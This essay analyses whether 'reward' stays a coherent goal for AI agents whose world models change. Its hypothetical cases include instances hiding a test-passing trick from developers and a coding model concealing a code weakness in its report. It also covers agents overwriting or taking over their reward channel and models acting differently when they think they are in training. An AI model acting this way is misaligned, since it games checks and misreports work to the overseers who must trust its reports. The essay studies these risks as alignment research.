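An agent that learns to distinguish a grader's verdict from the number used in training has revised its world model, and what it should do next may depend on that distinction. De Blanc's agent lost its temperature goal in this kind of revision, when its new model no longer included atoms. He thought an agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to percepts. Whether a reward-seeker avoids it depends on what connects its goal to reward.

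### Why reward might need no translation

The case for an exemption is strong, and de Blanc's formal setup makes it exact. He works with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a limited number of hidden states. At each time step the agent sends out a motor symbol, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. A table *A* gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. Suppose that each symbol *s* carries a reward *r*(*s*), and that the agent gives probability *p*(*z*) to the world being in state *z*. Its expected reward at that step is

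$$\sum_s r(s)\sum_z A(s\mid z)\,p(z).$$

A better model might have a thousand states instead of two, and those states might describe fields instead of atoms. The agent then needs a new *A* and a new *p*, but it can keep *r* without translating it, because the list of sensor symbols hasn't changed. It also has no reason to adopt a model that leaves the symbols out, since it judges models by how well they predict the symbols it receives.

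All this holds for a goal attached to the symbols themselves. De Blanc assumes that the agent's embodiment fixes the symbols, and he leaves time steps of a different length to future work. The length of a time step can matter to a reward-seeker. If a program reads the register once a second, holding it at 1 for a minute gives a total reward of 60. If the agent makes the program run twice as fast, the total is 120, and the agent has to decide whether it has really doubled its reward.

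A language model has a more basic difficulty, because its input normally contains no reward symbol. Its concepts of "my reward", "this episode" and "the reward process" are part of its beliefs about how companies train models, and it can revise those beliefs just as it can revise its beliefs about physics. A fully embedded agent can also revise its concept of "my input", because Orseau and Ring's model does not specify which part of the computation is the agent.

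### How de Blanc carries a goal into a new model

For goals that do need translating, de Blanc builds a map *φ* from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map is probabilistic, so one new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(z)=\sum_{y}\phi(y\mid z)\,U_{\text{old}}(y)$$

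The choice of *φ* depends only on the structure of the two models, meaning how actions lead from state to state and which sensor symbols each state produces, and not on how the states are labeled. *φ* should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and approximately if their structures are nearly the same.

To find such a map, the procedure also uses a second one, written *φ*⁻¹, that runs from the old states to the new. Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of an action in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back, and this detour should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. With *T*ˣ for the table of state changes that action *x* causes, and subscripts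 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the procedure minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero if they are identical. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term that the sizes of the tables don't allow. The version here follows the paper's text.)

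De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end got a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old position second from the left, the same map would have given the new middle position a utility of about 0.5.

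De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only this type of model and takes too much computation for large ones.

### A register with two ways of being high

This invented example applies the sensor part of this procedure to a reward channel. A robot's old model has two states, High and Low, and its goal is to be in High. Its new model splits High by cause, so the states are "high because a person approved", "high because something overwrote the register" and "low".

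If the robot's only sensor reads the register, the translation is easy. Both kinds of high produce a reading of 1, as the old High did, so both get a utility of 1. The robot is therefore indifferent between earning approval and overwriting the register, and it does whichever takes less effort.

Suppose the robot also has a camera that shows whether the person approves. In the old model, High means a register reading of 1 with visible approval, and Low means a reading of 0 without it. The overwritten register gives a 1 without approval, which the old model allows only if the camera is wrong in High or the register reading is wrong in Low. The translation therefore depends on which error is more likely under the old model. If that model has the register reading wrong once in 1,000 steps and the camera wrong once in 100, the probability of a 1 without approval is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01,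 in High and 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001, in Low, so the overwritten state resembles High much more than Low.

| Error rates in both models | Utility of "high because approved" | Utility of "high because overwritten" | Utility of "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register 0.1%, camera 1% | 1 | About 1 | 0 |
| Both 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Register 1%, camera 0.1% | 1 | About 0 | 0 |

The procedure gives an answer in each row, but error rates don't show whether overwriting was ever part of the goal. The old goal doesn't determine this either, because it used one term for two things that always occurred together. Including the terms for actions might change the numbers, but those terms depend on what the old model predicted would happen after an overwrite, not on what the agent preferred.

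De Blanc suggests another version of the problem, in which the agent has a single model but is given utilities for only some of its states and has to generalise to the rest. The robot fits this description well, because it has experienced high readings with approval and low readings without it, and has to generalise to the state in which the register is overwritten. A defender of the exemption would say that a true reward-seeker cares about the register reading, so that state has utility 1. This is right if somebody attached the goal to the reading. But if the robot learned its goal from cases in which reading and approval agreed, it has yet to work out whether the goal is tied to the reading alone, and the defender is assuming that it is.

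### The channel divides

In the register example, one number turns out to have two causes. A reward channel can also turn out to contain two numbers, such as a logged reward and a value used in training. Both numbers exist, so reward still has a value, but "my score" could now mean either one. OpenAI describes a model that, during a test about falsifying a survey, reasoned about maximising its final reward and caring only about its grade for the conversation. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably. This could just be loose wording, but a model that has never needed to separate these things may have no settled view of which one it is pursuing.

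Dividing the agent causes a reward-seeker more trouble than dividing the reward number. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that what we call a single agent today is often a group of instances running on several models. Their concern is legal liability, but the same facts make it unclear which rewards count as the agent's own. The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* distinguishes models that want reward only for the current episode from models that want it for a larger "self", such as every instance with the same weights. Suppose an instance has used a trick to pass its tests and is then asked, in a separate episode, to report what it did. Reporting the trick earns 1 and silence earns 0, but the report will lead the developers to fix the tests, which will reduce the reward of twenty other instances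 by 0.1 each. An instance that counts only its own episode's reward will report the trick, while one that counts every instance's reward will stay silent, because reporting would gain 1 but lose 2.

The essay argues that models may start with the wider view, because the texts they learn from refer to an AI by one name, as if it were one individual. It also suggests that a small change in the weights may be enough to move a model from one view to the other, since the model seeks reward under both and only its understanding of "self" differs. If so, a model could go from helping the developers find a trick to hiding it without giving up reward as its goal. Among the types of reward-seeker it considers, the essay tentatively gives a 55% probability to models that stay within the episode.

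The best reply is that "this input" needs no theory of identity, because each running copy receives its own percepts and can pursue the rewards among them. That works for a copy that already exists, but not for an agent deciding whether to be copied. Suppose it can stay single and get 0.6 per step, or become two copies that get 0.4 each. Copying raises the total to 0.8, but each copy gets less than the single agent would. AIXI's formula adds up one stream of future rewards, so it doesn't settle whether to compare 0.6 with the total or with what each copy gets. *The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) proposes a formal model for AIs that can be copied, but a designer using such a model must still choose whose rewards the agent adds up.

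Reward therefore stays defined when the channel divides, but it is a single, definite target only for an agent whose goal already refers to one particular number and one particular instance. Two copies of an agent can both keep "reward" as their goal and still work against each other.

### The channel ends

The exemption argument assumed that every model predicts some reward. But some of AIXI's hypotheses predict that percepts will stop, so the agent needs a value for a history with no next reward. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's usual value formula already implies one, because a missing reward adds nothing to the sum. An agent that maximizes this formula therefore treats the end of its percepts exactly like a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step.

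Wyeth and Hutter doubt that an agent must expect to die when a hypothesis stops making predictions. The agent could instead conclude that it doesn't know what comes next. One cautious rule is then to assume the worst possible continuation. This rule replaces the ordinary expected value with a Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected value among all complete probability distributions consistent with the hypothesis's predictions. A third option is to drop hypotheses once they stop predicting and rescale the others.

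If 0 is the lowest possible reward, assuming the worst gives the same values as assuming death. Otherwise the results can differ, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. The safe action always brings a reward of 1. Each time the agent takes the risky action, it is equally likely to receive a reward of 2 or to have its percepts stop. Rewards at the first step count for 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step.

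| How the agent treats missing percepts | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| As death, with no more reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| As unknown, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| By rescaling the remaining predictions | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values for death and note that the risky policy looks better if the agent assumes the worst than if it assumes death. The other figures follow from their definitions. The pessimist takes the risk because the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst it can assume after a gap is a constant reward of 1. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions usually mean death, and they don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism. So even though AIXI's reward symbols are fixed, someone still has to decide what value to assign when the reward is missing.

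For a language model, the more ordinary case is deployment, where text keeps arriving but nothing computes a reward. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker's behaviour then no longer has a defined target, because grader approval is undefined without a grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to their paper, gives the example of a model that has learned that it wants to please the grader and that the grader wants good behaviour. What the model has learned might not carry over to a setting without a clear grader. A monitor in deployment would lessen this problem, since Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes monitors.

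Mallen, in the essay on fitness-seekers, agrees that the behaviour of reward-seekers in deployment is ambiguous but thinks that some predictions are possible. Developers may keep training the model while it is in use, in which case reward never goes away. If they don't, the model may act as though it were still in training. Mallen separates models that condition on being in training from models that don't. A conditioning model chooses what would be best if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. A non-conditioning model gives its interest in reward less weight as it becomes more confident that training is over, and its other motives take up the slack. In symbols, with *q* for the model's credence that it is in training and *V* for the value that its other motives give to an action *a*, a simple version is:

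$$\text{conditioning: } \mathbb{E}[R\mid a,\text{training}]\qquad\quad \text{non-conditioning: } q\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid a,\text{training}]+(1-q)\,V(a)$$

Suppose a coding model assigns a 1% chance to being in training. It can write a report that hides a weakness in its code, which a grader would score at 1, or one that mentions the weakness, which a grader would score at 0.7. By its other motives, the honest report is worth 0.5 and the misleading one 0. If the model conditions on being in training, it compares 1 with 0.7 and hides the weakness. If it doesn't, it weights the grader's scores by 1% and its other motives by 99%. Hiding the weakness is then worth 0.01 and mentioning it is worth 0.007 + 0.495, or about 0.5, so the model mentions it.

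A model with no other motives needs no special rule to behave like the conditioning model. If it places no value on what happens in deployment, *q* multiplies the value of every action equally, so the model ranks its actions the same way whether *q* is one in a million or one in two, provided its actions don't affect *q*. This is probably the best reply to the claim that reward becomes undefined, since the model only has to think that a grader might exist. Mallen adds that training could favour conditioning, because a model that wrongly believed it was deployed might try less hard and score worse. But he expects this pressure to be weak if the model is never as confident during training that it is deployed as it will be when it actually is.

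The reply gets weaker as the model gets stronger evidence that it is no longer in training. A model that conditions on being in training has to imagine the most likely way that could still be true, which is easy for an ordinary coding task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers a model that sees that its work has transformed its surroundings and knows that its developers don't train deployed models. It might still condition on training or fall back on other drives, but its behaviour is largely undetermined, possibly even from its own point of view. Two models with the same training could imagine different graders for such a situation and act differently to please them.

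Developers could also supply the missing value. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving models a motive to score highly on whatever they believe is the current scoring function. In deployment, the developers would guarantee the maximum score as long as the model didn't behave dangerously. Reward would then have a value again for a model that trusted the promise. But every safe action would earn the same score, so how well the model worked would depend on its other motives.

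### The agent controls the whole channel

An agent with a delusion box keeps pursuing reward, but only because its designers decided which number counts as reward. An agent that controls every step from the reward to the training update has to choose which number to pursue, because it can't always make them all high at once. Suppose a training method scores each of eight attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, and calls the result the advantage. If the agent sets all eight rewards to 1, the average is also 1, so every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing. If it sets the current attempt's reward to 1 and the others to 0, the current attempt's advantage is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Both plans give the current attempt the highest possible reward, but only the second reinforces it.

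A narrower notion of "self" makes control harder to interpret. Mallen considers agents that care only about the return on their current action. If several actions together gain control of the reward system, the agents taking the last ones can decide which actions to reward, and they have no direct interest in rewarding the earlier ones. He thinks they might cooperate anyway, because they would give up almost nothing by doing so.

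Reward stays defined when the agent fully controls its reward channel, since each number in the channel has whatever value the agent gives it. Reward may become less determinate, because the agent can now separately change links in the channel that used to change together. It is harder to say whether the agent retains reward as its goal. Once the number is at its maximum and secure, the agent can still have that goal, but it no longer favours any of the remaining actions.

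### The scale is an artefact

An agent might learn to aim for a reward of 255 and then discover that 255 is the largest number an eight-bit register can hold. A sixteen-bit register could hold 65,535. The agent's past rewards fit the goals of filling the register, reaching 255 and reaching the largest possible number, but these goals now require different actions.

De Blanc's procedure would keep the old limit. A new state's utility is an average of old utilities, so it can never exceed the highest of them. If utility in the old model ran from 0 to 255, a reading of 65,535 has a utility of at most 255, and the agent gains nothing by enlarging the register. An agent that simply wants a larger number would reject this translation, and it might never be satisfied. Suppose it can add one bit to the register per step, it receives a reward only once, when it fills the register, and each step of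 delay reduces the reward's value by 10%. Waiting one more step roughly doubles the number, which multiplies its present value by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Waiting another step is therefore always better than filling the register now, but an agent that always waits never receives the reward.

Wyeth and Hutter use a similar case to show that some utility functions have no optimal policy. Their agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at step *t*, so acting later is always better but never acting is worst. They rule out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference. AIXI's designers likewise put limits on reward. These requirements make the mathematics work, but they don't settle whether an agent should keep respecting its limit after finding that the limit is an accident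 of hardware.

The zero point of the reward scale can also be an artefact. Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't affect an agent's choices, but Martin and colleagues prove that it does if percepts can end. Suppose an agent that knows its environment expects 0.6 per step if it carries on. It will carry on rather than take an action that certainly ends its percepts, which is worth 0. If a programmer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, carrying on is worth −0.4 per step and ending is still worth 0. The agent then ends its percepts at the first opportunity, although the programmer thought of the change as a new choice of units.

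Reward has a value on any given scale, but past experience may not determine which scale the agent's goal refers to. Mallen finds it plausible that an agent could want return but not care about very high values. Such an agent has the least to lose from discovering this ambiguity.

### Whether the concept survives reflection

Mallen doubts that reward would remain a central goal for an AI capable enough to consider such discoveries. He argues that "reward", "return" and "influence" apply poorly to many situations, so they are less likely to be central to the thinking of more powerful AIs, which have many more options. He asks what such an AI would make of having full control of the reward process, or of the stars. A concept learned from graded coding tasks gives a model little guidance on what to do with control of the stars.

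He also expects motives to compete. A model that mostly wants reward now may also care slightly about something long-term, and only the long-term goal gives it much reason to influence what later instances want. In the later essay, Mallen adds that an intelligent agent could notice how much depends on what it concludes it wants, which gives it a reason to reflect, with unpredictable results. One speculation in the essay on reward beyond the episode is that a model might, on reflection, come to see the line between episodes as arbitrary and start caring about reward for other instances as well.

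Nobody has tested these claims on a model that could change its own goals. The measurements on o3 concern what models do when they believe a grader has a preference, not what they would conclude about reward after long reflection. Mallen calls his analysis speculative, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A vague concept can still be a good goal. Someone who wants to own land near a lake doesn't stop wanting it after learning that lawyers disagree about who could own land on the Moon. A reward-seeker could likewise pursue reward wherever the word clearly applies and treat the remaining cases as equally good. Further training would also keep reinforcing behaviour that earned reward in the ordinary cases.

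The theorem about realistic agents seems to support this reply, because an agent that judges changes to its goal by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal. But it has this reason only when the change would make things worse by the present goal. If an agent has secured the maximum reward, or is certain that no grader exists, it may rate all its remaining options equally, including some that change its goal. An agent that wanted only reward would then have no reason to either change its goal or keep it, while an agent with even a slight interest in something else could choose based on that interest.
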